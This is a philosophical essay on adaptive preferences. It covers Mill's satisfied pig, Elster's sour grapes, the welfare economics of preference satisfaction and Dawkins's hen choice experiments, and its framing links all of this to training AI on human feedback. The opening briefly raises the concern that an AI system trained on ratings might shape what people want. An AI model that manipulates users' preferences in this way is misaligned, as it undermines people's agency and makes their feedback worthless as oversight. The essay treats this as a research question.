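# Adaptive preferences and the satisfied pig: when stated preferences mislead about what is good, and what this means for training AI on human feedback

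## Why a stated preference may mislead about what is good

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options were closed to them. Jon Elster, the Norwegian social theorist who gave the best-known account of the idea, illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Such preferences cause trouble wherever people's wants are used as a guide to what is good for them. Economists use them this way when they rank policies by what people would pay for the results, and doctors do so when they ask patients to rate their own lives. AI companies now do it too when they train systems partly on human ratings of their answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that we cannot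 tell from expressed preferences alone whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want.

The underlying argument does not even require closed options. It requires only a being with a narrow range of experience, such as the contented pig that John Stuart Mill compared with a discontented human being. In general form it runs:

1. A being knows only option A.
2. It prefers A and is content with it.
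3. If it came to know option B, it would prefer B, or at least might.
4. So its present preference for A is weak evidence that A is better for it than B.

This conclusion allows that A may be better, and it doesn't justify moving the being from A to B. A report supports a hypothesis to the degree that the report is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so it is weak evidence when the two likelihoods are close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who know both options, 80% of those better suited to A say they prefer A, as do 20% of those better suited to B. Hearing "I prefer A" from one of these people multiplies the odds that A suits them better by four. Now suppose that among people who have only ever known A, 95% say they prefer it, regardless of which option would suit them better. Hearing the same words from one of them doesn't change the odds.

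The third premise is the weak point. If "would" is replaced with "might", the premise is true of nearly everyone, since a contented cook who has never been a monk might have preferred the monastery. The argument would then discount every preference formed within a single way of life, which is almost all of them. Anyone who applies it to a particular case therefore needs a reason to think that this being would prefer B, such as reports from people who have lived both ways or signs of an interest that A leaves unmet. Even a later switch to preferring B would not settle whether B is better. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* retells. Someone who starts taking the drug comes to want it, but that desire is no sign that starting was a good idea.

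### Preference, satisfaction and well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Because it belongs to a particular agent, it differs from the claim that X simply is better than Y. A preference also requires two things to compare, whereas a person can be content with A without comparing it to anything. To prefer A to B, she needs some idea of B, however thin or mistaken, and the argument is about whether that idea can be trusted.

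A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, or how they rate something when asked. A revealed preference is what their choices among available options suggest they prefer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving out mental states altogether. Under the simplest formal rule in that tradition, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. If Y was never in the set, her choices carry no information about how she ranks it, so they can't correct what she says about it. A researcher who wants to know how she ranks options she never had has to ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of treating her answer, as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. That access is not much help, though,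 in judging an option she has never experienced.

"Satisfaction" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean a feeling or judgement, which people report when a survey asks how satisfied they are with their lives. It can also mean that the world matches what a person wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that on the standard view a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. If a mother wants her son safe in harbour, her desire is fulfilled when he docks, even if she doesn't hear of it for a week.

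Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Health is only part of it. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on well-being that giving money to a charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families, and the argument affects each differently. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. They can agree that the contented being is doing well, since contentment is much of what they count, so the argument threatens only the step from "it prefers A" to "A gives it more pleasure than B would". Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. The argument threatens their view most, because the being does get what it wants. Objective-list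 theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people for reasons other than that people enjoy or want them. They never took a preference to be decisive, so they lose little except a convenient way to infer well-being from surveys and purchases. Their difficulty is explaining how something can be good for a person who will never care about it, and critics call their attempts to do so elitist.

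### Evidence of the good, or what makes it good

When we judge a person's well-being, we can treat their preference for something as evidence that it is good for them, or as what makes it good for them, in the way that votes make a candidate the winner.

Economists moved from the evidential view to the constitutive one during the twentieth century. According to Heathwood, A.C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used people's desires, measured in money, because he needed something he could measure. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took preference satisfaction to be well-being itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

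Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, because people often prefer things for the sake of others, and false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for themselves. They hold that preferences are still good but fallible evidence of welfare. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions that Daniel Hausman attaches to this claim. The person must have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, be a competent judge of what serves her well-being, and be choosing with her own well-being in view. Hersch gives the example of a drink laced with arsenic. Choosing to drink it is not evidence that it is good for the drinker if she doesn't know about the arsenic, because she lacks a true belief about what she is choosing. The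 same holds if she drinks it knowingly because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned, since she is not choosing for her own good.

A being that has experienced only A is a poor judge of how A compares with B, so its preference between them is weak evidence of which is better. People can accept this without changing their theory of well-being.

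If preferences make things good, the argument is much harder even to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sheltered orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. If the best life for him is the one he most prefers, then staying is best and his preference cannot be mistaken. Yet it seems quite possible that his life would go better outside.

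Desire theorists have replies, but each has a problem. The usual one is that the best life for a person is the one he would want if he were fully informed. James Griffin objected that satisfying these informed wants may not benefit the person as he is. Giving Griffin caviar now does him no good merely because he would want it if he had an educated palate. Another reply is to add up satisfied desires over a whole life instead of asking the monk which life he prefers. Outside the monastery he would have acquired new desires, perhaps satisfied more of them, and so perhaps done better. But Heathwood observes that a person may prefer a life with less preference satisfaction in it, so the two methods can give different answers. A theorist who adds up satisfied desires can conclude that the monk chose the worse life only by setting aside the monk's own ranking of lives, and respect for that ranking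 drew people like Harsanyi to the theory.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a preference can be mistaken at all. Followers of David Hume hold that reason can criticise a preference only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. The monk's ignorance gives them some grounds for criticism, but they have very little to criticise when someone has, without any false belief, come to prefer the best of what happens to be available.

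### Limited experience, adaptation and influence

Suppose a woman says she would rather spend her summers at home than travel abroad. She could afford to travel and nobody has discouraged her, but she has never been abroad, so she may prefer home because she has nothing to compare it with. In that case, her preference reflects limited experience, and she could test it fairly by spending two weeks in Portugal.

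Or she may have travelled every year until she was forty, loved it, and then lost the income that paid for it. Travel has dropped out of her feasible set, the options she can actually choose, and over the years she has come to find airports dreary and to prefer her own garden. She knows what travel is like, but her taste has adapted to losing the option. We could test this by seeing whether she wants to travel again once she can afford it.

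In a third version she has both the money and the experience, but her husband hates flying and has spent ten years reminding her how miserable she was in Rome. If she is mistaken, the error comes from his influence, and it matters what he stands to gain. These causes mix in real households, where the husband who does the persuading may also control the bank account.

Hausman's conditions rule out some of these preferences. The woman who has never travelled is a doubtful judge of travel, and the husband may well have left his wife with false beliefs about Rome. But the woman who lost her income can meet all the conditions as Hersch states them. She has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, which no longer include travel. She knows both kinds of summer at first hand, and she is thinking of her own good. Her preference may still be poor evidence about the option she lost, even if it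 is excellent evidence about the ones she has left.

An adaptive preference may also be sound, since having arisen by adaptation does not show that it misleads. Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that where such preferences are a problem, adaptation does not explain why. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) takes up his challenge and finds that philosophers do not agree on what does. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. The former traveller might be an example. At forty she would have seen her later contentment with the garden as a sad comedown, but at sixty it is a large part of why her summers are pleasant.

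### Why defer to preferences anyway

One reason to trust people's preferences is that they usually know their own lives better than anyone else does. They know what their days are like, what they have already tried, and which of their aims they would give up last. They also have to live with the result of acting on those preferences. A more theoretical reason, which Heathwood takes from Peter Railton, is that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware.

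Overriding preferences also invites paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interference by a state or an individual with another person, against that person's will, on the ground that the person will be better off or safer for it. Examples include motorcycle helmet laws and a doctor withholding a diagnosis. Weak paternalists would interfere only when the means people choose are likely to defeat their own ends, whereas strong paternalists would also interfere when they consider the ends mistaken. A weak paternalist may hold back a man who is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may stop him if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Stopping someone who acts on a preference formed in ignorance is closer to weak paternalism, but stopping someone who knows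 the facts and has adapted to them means correcting her ends, which requires much more justification.

One can discount a preference without being paternalistic. One can judge that the monk's preference is poor evidence of what is good for him and still think it wrong to force him to go to the grange. If being respected as an independent agent is itself part of a good life, forcing him destroys some of the good it was meant to provide. Mill thought a man's way of arranging his existence was best "because it is his own mode". The person forcing him could also make the same errors, since a gardener who has never lived in a monastery has experienced only one of the two lives.

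Governments cannot always just leave people alone, because they have to decide what to fund and need some measure of what helps. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that calling preferences fallible evidence does not yet solve the problem for welfare economics. Hersch objects more specifically that Hausman's account gives no reason to follow people's choices when other measures favour a different policy. Hausman uses platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it, to tell good judges from bad ones without a theory of well-being. But such platitudes equally support using life-satisfaction surveys, or objective indicators such as life expectancy and literacy.

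## Mill's satisfied pig and the judge who knows both sides

Mill compares the pig with the human being in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, which first appeared in a magazine in 1861. A teaching anthology reprints the passage as Mill's *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*. Utilitarians judge actions by the happiness they produce, and Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Many of his contemporaries found this degrading. They said that if only pleasure is worth having for its own sake, a human life has no higher aim than a pig's, and the doctrine is "worthy only of swine". Ancient critics had used the same insult against the followers of Epicurus. In Mill's own day, the essayist Thomas Carlyle mocked "pig philosophy". Saunders notes in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* that commentators often take Carlyle to be Mill's target, though Mill named nobody.

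Mill replied, as Epicureans always had, that the critics were the ones insulting humanity, because they assumed that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. If that were true, a rule of life good enough for pigs would be good enough for people. But people also have intellect, imagination and moral feeling, and once they are aware of these faculties, they don't consider a life happy unless it uses them.

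Earlier utilitarians had defended the pleasures of the mind because they last longer, cost less and carry less risk than the pleasures of the body. Mill thought they had proved their case, but their defence makes poetry better than a parlour game only because poetry usually yields more pleasure in the end. He wanted to say that some kinds of pleasure are better than others as pleasures, even in smaller amounts, and for that he needed a way to compare kinds.

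### The test

Mill left the comparison to people who have experienced both pleasures, whom he called the only competent judges. His test runs:

1. Take two pleasures, A and B, and find people who know both and can still enjoy both.
2. Find out which they prefer as a pleasure, setting aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them prefer A, then A is the more desirable pleasure.
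4. If they would keep A even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of B that they are capable of enjoying, then A is so much higher in quality that quantity hardly matters.
5. If the judges disagree, the majority among them decides.

Mill then applied the test to whole ways of living. He called it an unquestionable fact that people who know and can enjoy two ways of living prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, he wrote, even if convinced that the fool was better satisfied. Mill offered no survey in support, but he suggested that the preference comes from a "sense of dignity" that everyone has in some degree and that makes people unwilling to sink to what they feel is a lower grade of existence.

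A hedonist who counts only the amount of pleasure in a life might have to rank a sufficiently comfortable pig's life above a human being's. Mill avoided this by distinguishing happiness from contentment. A being with few capacities is easily contented because it has the best chance of satisfying them all, but it misses the pleasures that require capacities it lacks. Mill concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". He added that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question, while the human being knows both.

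Mill's best argument for relying on experienced people is that there is nobody else to ask. Even someone who cares only about the quantity of pleasure and pain has to rely on people who have felt both to judge which of two pains is sharper, or whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain. Mill argued that if we accept their judgment about amounts, we should also accept it about kinds.

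Plato had used much the same argument more than two thousand years earlier. In the ninth book of the *Republic*, he divides the soul into three parts, which take pleasure in learning, in honour, and in satisfying appetites and having the money to pay for them. People ruled by each part think their own life is the most pleasant, so Plato leaves the decision to the philosopher, who has experienced all three kinds of pleasure. The philosopher has known the pleasures of appetite and honour since childhood, but a man devoted to money may never have enjoyed learning anything. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) finds the two arguments closely parallel, including Plato's demand that the judge have insight and reasoning as well as experience. Gibbs doubts that Mill borrowed knowingly. Mill reread all of Plato in Greek in 1865 for a review, and his complaints about Plato there suggest that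 he did not notice the resemblance to his own recently published chapter.

Plato's philosopher compares only pleasures within a human life and doesn't claim to know what it is like to be an animal. Plato was also less sure than Mill that everyone who knew human life would choose it again. In the myth that ends the *Republic*, dead souls pick their next lives, and *No Philosophy for Swine* (Hauskeller, 2011) points out that several famous humans choose to be animals. Orpheus becomes a swan, Ajax a lion and Agamemnon an eagle.

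### Evidence of quality, or what quality consists in

Mill's wording leaves open whether the judges' preference is evidence that one pleasure is better or is what makes it better. He introduced the test as the "one possible answer" to the question of what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, which suggests that the preference makes the pleasure better. But the test itself reads like a method for finding out which pleasure is already better.

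Hauskeller and Saunders disagree about most of this, but both reject the constitutive reading, on which the judges' preference makes a pleasure higher. Hauskeller compares the judges to a car dealer. A buyer who knows nothing about cars might sensibly look at what the dealer drives, but the dealer's choice doesn't make the car good. He chose it because it is more reliable or easier to handle. Hauskeller complains that Mill never names the equivalent features of a higher pleasure. He argues that "quality" is a placeholder, so saying that intellectual pleasures are more valuable because they have more of it just means that they are more valuable because they are more valuable.

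Saunders answers that Mill does give a hint when he mentions the sense of dignity, and that the judges prefer poetry to childish games because they consider it nobler. Hauskeller thinks this answer gives up hedonism, since nobility is not an amount of pleasure and a person might value it for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. Saunders replies that Mill openly gave up purely quantitative hedonism when he said that quality counts. Whether the remaining view should still be called hedonism matters less here than how well the judges can tell which pleasures are better.

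That question makes sense only on the evidential reading. If the judges' preference constitutes quality, they can't be wrong about it, and the pig's opinion is irrelevant rather than mistaken. If their preference is evidence of quality, they are witnesses, and we can ask about their experience and biases. The evidential reading also removes one of Hauskeller's puzzles. He finds it strange that Mill lets competent judges disagree and then follows the majority, because people who are all competent ought to agree. But competent witnesses often disagree, and if each is right more than half the time and they judge independently, the majority is a better guide than any one of them. On this reading, though, Mill could no longer say that there can be "no appeal" from the judges' verdict.

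In *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, Millgram draws a further condition on using witnesses from Mill's writings on logic. Mill held that until we know the cause of an observed regularity, we can't rely on it outside the circumstances in which we observed it. Even if educated Victorians preferred poetry to drinking, Mill could not assume, without knowing why, that people in another society would too. Millgram thinks Mill had an explanation in mind, drawn from the psychology of his day, in which pleasure spreads from one idea to others that the mind has linked with it. Someone who had a happy childhood in a neighbourhood, for example, comes to like the neighbourhood. But this explanation could also weaken the judges' testimony. If a man enjoys poetry because his schooling linked it with praise and good company, his preference may be better evidence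 about his schooling than about poetry.

### Whether any amount of a lower pleasure is enough

Interpreters have long disputed the fourth step of the test. Some take Mill to mean that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. They call this a lexical ranking because it resembles the order of words in a dictionary, where a word that begins with J comes before a word that begins with K, whatever letters follow. Millgram reads Mill this way, and a line from Mill's 1854 diary seems to support the interpretation: "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower."

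Critics find the lexical view absurd, and *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* (Beaumont, 2021) adapts one of their examples. One life has abundant pleasure from books and none from dessert, while another has slightly less pleasure from books and plenty from dessert. If books rank lexically above dessert, the first life must be better, but hardly anyone would choose it.

Saunders denies that Mill was committed to this. The fourth step applies only if judges would refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure, and it leaves open how often they would. Quality can outweigh any quantity when the gap in quality is large enough, but ordinary trade-offs apply when the gap is small. Saunders illustrates this with a committee that ranks philosophers by their publications. Edmund Gettier wrote one famous paper in 1963 and nothing else of note. The committee might reasonably rank him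 below someone who wrote many papers that were each only slightly worse, but no number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate essay would outweigh his.

Beaumont takes a position between these two. He thinks Mill did mean the fourth step as a requirement for superior quality, but he points to the phrase about the quantity that the judges' "nature is capable of". No one can experience more than a lifetime's worth of anything, so on Mill's wording a higher pleasure need only outweigh the most that a single being could get from the lower one. On this lifetime reading, even a human life with very little mental pleasure is better than the most pleasant life any one pig could have, whereas on the lexical reading it is better than any number of pleasant pig lives put together.

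The lifetime reading still looks harsh if it means that a page of Plato beats a lifetime of desserts. Beaumont answers that Mill was ranking ways of life. On this view, the judges compare the enjoyment of living as a human being, desserts included, with the enjoyment of living as a pig. Within a human life, the choice between a book and a pudding may be a matter of quantity alone. Davies reaches a similar view with a simpler argument in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*. People often turn down an evening with friends for a takeaway and mindless television, and that isn't irrational, but they would refuse to permanently give up the capacity to enjoy friends.

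### Are the judges any good?

Hauskeller's bluntest objection is that people who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. He assumes that someone who prefers opera to sex would choose opera whenever she could, and observes that even academics do not. This objection relies on the judges' revealed preferences, whereas Mill would have given more weight to what they think when calm. Mill wrote that people choose the nearer good out of weakness, though they know it is less valuable, just as they ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Saunders adds that the choice often involves no weakness. After several hours of poetry, a person may get little more pleasure from it, and it then makes sense to have some cake.

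Mill had a different explanation for people who give up the higher pleasures altogether. Many begin life with enthusiasm for everything noble and end it lazy and selfish. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", he wrote, and in most young people it dies because their work and company give them no chance to use it. He believed they then turn to the lower pleasures because these are the only ones within reach, or the only ones they can still enjoy, and not because they have weighed both kinds and prefer the lower. Hauskeller accuses Mill of contradicting himself, since a person cannot both know that a pleasure is higher and have become unable to enjoy it. But Mill was describing different people, such as a man who skips tonight's concert knowing what he is missing and one who may no longer know after thirty years without music.

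The second explanation creates another problem, because people can lose the capacity for simpler pleasures as well as nobler ones. A musician may lose the ability to enjoy a tune he loved at fifteen, and someone who has trained her palate may no longer enjoy cheap wine. Such people have experienced both kinds of pleasure, but they are poor judges of the simpler kind for the same reason that Mill's disappointed idealist is a poor judge of the nobler kind. Mill's requirement that a judge remain "equally susceptible" to both would exclude them too. It might leave few judges, since he also says that many people in all ages have broken down trying to combine the two.

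It is also unclear how to tell who is still susceptible. Hauskeller argues that in practice Mill decides this by looking at what people prefer. On this reading, anyone who prefers the lower pleasures must have lost the capacity for the higher, so only those who prefer the higher remain as judges, and their agreement proves nothing. People often do use the test this way, but one could instead check for competence before looking at preferences, for example by watching whether a person still becomes absorbed in a novel when given one, and still enjoys her supper. Judges selected this way could prefer either kind of pleasure. Neither Mill nor Plato carried out such a check.

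Saunders argues that Mill's opponents already believed poetry was better than parlour games, so Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could agree. Mill would then not need the check. This is a good defence of Mill against Carlyle, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the judges to correct the pig or the fool, because the fool never agreed that poetry was better.

The judges' refusals are also hard to interpret. Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He declines. He also declines her second offer, which is every book ever written and the time to read them, on condition that he gives up all bodily pleasure. Davies similarly imagines becoming something like a robot, with a rich mental life and no bodily pleasures, and finds that no amount of mental pleasure would persuade him to do it. If refusing the first offer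 shows that books are a higher pleasure than sex, refusing the second shows that sex is a higher pleasure than books. A simpler explanation is that people want some of both kinds of pleasure.

Saunders concedes the point about variety, which he credits to another critic, Kristin Schaupp. He says a fair test would compare some amount of pleasure A with some amount of pleasure B, and would never offer both on one side. Mill's comparison with the pig fails this test, because a human being can eat, sleep in the sun and also read, whereas the pig can only do the first two. A person who became a pig would lose something and gain nothing new, so refusing to become one doesn't show which kind of pleasure is better. Saunders allows that Mill was perhaps mistaken to slide from comparing pleasures to comparing ways of life.

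Beaumont's defence depends on that slide. It deals with the opera-goer who stays at home, but it makes Mill rely on a comparison that nobody is qualified to make, since no judge has ever been a pig. People and pigs share some pleasures, such as eating, but experience them differently. Gibbs notes that a gourmet's enjoyment depends on imagination, memory and educated judgement, and isn't strictly comparable with that of a pig at its trough. Equally, a person doesn't know what rooting for acorns is like for a pig. Mill's picture of the pig also seems poorly informed. Davies remarks that it isn't plausible to say pigs lack emotions or fellow feeling, which are among the things Mill counted as higher.

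When a person imagines being a pig, she usually imagines being herself in a sty, bored and ashamed. The shame comes from the sense of dignity that, by Mill's own account, explains why she would refuse to become a pig, and a pig would presumably not feel it. She knows only the human side of the comparison, just as the pig knows only its own. Almost everyone would refuse whether or not the pig's life is good for the pig, so the refusal is no evidence either way.

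Mill's example of the ignorant man who becomes educated is much stronger than his example of the pig, though he presents them as equally secure. A woman who learned to read at forty has lived both without and with reading as the same person, with much the same body and many of the same attachments. Her testimony is imperfect because learning may have changed what she cares about as well as what she knows, a problem philosophers discuss as transformative experience, but she is still comparing two things that have happened to her. Adults can make a similar comparison with childhood. Aristotle wrote that nobody would choose to live with the mind of a child for a whole life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy, and every adult has been a child.

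### Hens that tried both

Humans have also misjudged animals in a case that could be tested. In 1965 the Brambell Committee, which reported on intensive farming in Britain, recommended against floors of fine hexagonal wire in battery cages because its members thought the wire would hurt the hens' feet. Eight years later B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black gave hens a choice of floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire to the coarser mesh the committee had recommended.

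Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour at Oxford, applied the same approach to the larger question of the cage itself. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) proposed preference tests as one way to learn about suffering, which nobody can measure directly in another animal. Some of her hens had lived in battery cages and others outdoors, so each group could be said to know only its own side until the experiment introduced it to the other.

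In her 1985 essay *The Scientific Basis for Assessing Suffering in Animals*, Dawkins describes the main choice she gave hens. She started each hen in the middle of a corridor, where it could see a battery cage at one end and an outside run at the other, and let it walk into either. Most of the battery-kept hens went into the run the first time. A few went into the cage, probably, Dawkins thought, because they were used to it and did not seem to know what the run was. After a few minutes in the run, these hens chose it too by their second or third choice. Dawkins reported in the original paper that hens that had lived outdoors preferred the run consistently and by a wide margin.

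The battery-kept hens are the more informative group. An outdoor hen that walks into the run may like it better or may just be going where she feels at home, and her choice looks the same either way. Habit can't explain why a battery hen leaves her familiar cage for the run. Curiosity might explain a first visit, but it is less likely to explain why hens that at first avoided the run chose it after they had been inside.

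These few hens come closer than any human being to meeting Mill's conditions. They tried both options and kept the faculties of a hen throughout, so nobody had to guess what a run is like for a creature with a different body and different interests. Their first preference rested on inexperience and disappeared with a little experience. Most of the hens, however, chose the run before experiencing it, so dismissing every inexperienced hen's preference would have meant dismissing these correct guesses along with the mistakes.

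In another 1977 experiment, Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen and found no preference between them. She called the result surprising and suggested that the hens may not have seen much difference, since both were indoors and the pen was mainly larger, with wood shavings on the floor. A human observer would probably have expected any hen to prefer the extra room.

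### What a choice test can and can't establish

Later experiments make it harder to infer what is good for a hen from her choices. One difficulty is that prior experience strongly influenced choice in the 1977 tests but did not always do so. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred larger cages to smaller ones and grass floors to wire, and would choose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. According to Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens*, that study used 16 birds and found no significant difference between those that had lived in cages and those that had lived outside. This sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. Three of the birds preferred wire to grass, and Faure (1994), in *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens*, later found that some groups, or at least some individuals, may prefer a small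 cage. Hens can apparently differ in taste, so an average preference for grass doesn't show that grass is better for each bird.

A choice is also weak evidence of how much the animal cares. A hen that always picks grass over wire may find wire unbearable or only slightly worse. Dawkins therefore set the run against food and companions in her 1977 study, and later made the idea more precise by borrowing from economics. *From an animal's point of view* (Dawkins, 1990) treats the "price" an animal will accept to reach or escape a situation, such as effort or discomfort, as an index of how it feels about that situation. A rat that crosses an electrified grid to reach a mate gives better evidence of wanting one than a rat that only has to press a lever. If an animal keeps working for something as the required effort or discomfort increases, economists would call its demand inelastic, and Dawkins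 argues that withholding such things is likely to make the animal suffer.

But measures of a preference's strength can disagree. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that to reach litter, the loose material hens scratch in, hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around. Flooring seemed to matter to them at least as much as space. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, used operant conditioning, in which an animal must perform a trained action to get what it wants, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that hens gave litter a low priority compared with a larger cage. The ranking seems to depend partly on what the hens had to do to express it, so neither result can be taken as their settled preference.

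A choice test may also capture only a short-term preference. Dawkins presented her 1981 results as showing the hens' immediate response to their surroundings. If a hen squeezes into a tiny cage to scratch in litter for a few minutes, that doesn't show she would choose to live there, and even a steady preference could be for something that makes her ill. This may be why Dawkins no longer relies on choice alone. In the interview *What Do Animals Want?*, she recommends asking whether the animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. People can answer both questions by measurement, but a choice test helps with only the second.

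In 1967 B. A. Baldwin and D. L. Ingram ran a similar experiment with pigs, which used switches they could work with their snouts to control heat and light. A farmer could use such an experiment to learn which of two sties a pig prefers after trying both. But no experiment could let a pig try being Socrates and then show, as a pig, which life it prefers.

Mill was right to set the pig's opinion aside, but that leaves us with only what we had reason to believe before we heard it. We would need further evidence to conclude that the human life is better for the one who lives it. The human's refusal to change places doesn't provide that evidence, because it is as predictable as the pig's contentment. Dawkins could conclude more about the hens that first walked into the cage, because she had watched what they did after a few minutes in the run.

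## The fox and the grapes: Elster's account of adaptive preferences

Unlike Mill's pig, which never wanted to be Socrates, the fox in the fable wanted the grapes until he found that he couldn't reach them, and then decided they were sour. In *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster uses the fable against utilitarianism. If only satisfying wants counts, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them, so it seems wrong to justify keeping them from him by his lack of interest. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get.

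Elster raised the question for every theory that judges social arrangements by what people want. He thought it arose even for John Rawls, whose theory of justice is about distributing general-purpose goods such as income, because Rawls would still need preferences to compare different mixtures of these goods. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) contains a slightly different version of the essay, and "adaptive preference" has since become the standard term.

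For Elster, a preference is adaptive if the person's wants have adjusted to the available options without her intending it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that this definition concerns only how a preference forms. It involves no objective standard of well-being, unlike Amartya Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's criticisms of contentment in deprivation. Economists had also used "adaptive" for tastes that change through learning.

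### Five neighbouring processes

Elster distinguishes adaptation from five processes with similar causes or effects. One is learning, which he illustrates with an example from Sen. A farm labourer stays in the country although a factory job would pay him more, and an economist would normally conclude that country life is worth the lost wages to him. Sen pointed out that the labourer might come to prefer the city after moving there. For Elster, the reason for the change matters. If the labourer has learned something about city life, he will probably still prefer it even if he has to return to the farm, but if he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again and his preference will change back. Elster admits that reversibility is an imperfect test, since addiction can be irreversible too.

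Habituation also causes trouble for Mill's appeal to competent judges. Elster agrees that someone who has lived both ways deserves more weight than someone who has lived only one way. But if a labourer always prefers the place where he currently lives, whether city or country, his preference is little evidence of which life is better. Elster suggests that governments could let people try alternatives without committing themselves, though he worries that someone who grew up in town and country in alternate years would be better informed but have less character.

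Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They already want to stay together when they restrict their options, whereas the fox changes what he wants after finding the grapes out of reach. Elster notes that precommitment can turn into adaptive preference. A couple who marry to protect their love may eventually love each other only because leaving is difficult, and some people refuse to marry because they want to be sure that this isn't why they love each other.

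Manipulation requires someone to shape another person's wants on purpose. The political theorist Steven Lukes called this "the supreme exercise of power", because people who want only what their rulers allow them will not resist. Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can often shape wants deliberately. The contentment of the poor may benefit the rich, but that benefit doesn't explain why the poor are content. They adapt because they would find constant frustration unbearable, and they may invent a justification for their rulers without help.

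Character planning means deliberately trying to change what one wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A man who plans his character notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and tries to want something else. The fox doesn't decide to change. Elster thinks he is moved by something more like a drive, perhaps the need to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of thoughts that don't fit together. The results may differ as well. In a less than perfect marriage, a man can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Both reduce his frustration, but cultivating his wife's good points gives him more to enjoy. Adaptation usually means disparaging what one can't have, and it often goes further than it needs to.

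Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about his situation, while adaptation changes how he values it. An employee who fails to get a promotion is thinking wishfully if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, and adapting if he tells himself that the top job isn't worth having.

By this standard the fox is a poor example of Elster's concept. Whether grapes are sour is a question of fact, and Elster concedes that in the French version of the fable, where the fox calls the grapes too green, the fox is deluded about them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, says the fable illustrates the problem "slightly inaccurately". A fox with a true adaptive preference would admit that the grapes were sweet but no longer want them. Much of the later disagreement about the fox depends on whether a philosopher has in mind a fox that is wrong about the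 grapes or one that has stopped wanting them.

### Signs of adaptation

Outsiders can rarely observe how somebody came to want something, so Elster looked for signs of adaptation in the preferences themselves. He tentatively proposed a condition for autonomous preferences, roughly those that are a person's own. Let S1 and S2 be two feasible sets, and let P1 and P2 be the person's strict preferences when facing each. Then no two options x and y, feasible or not, should be such that x P1 y and y P2 x.

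A change in what is available may create a preference or reduce one to indifference, but it should not reverse one. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he may stop caring about fine distinctions between varieties of grape. But if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries.

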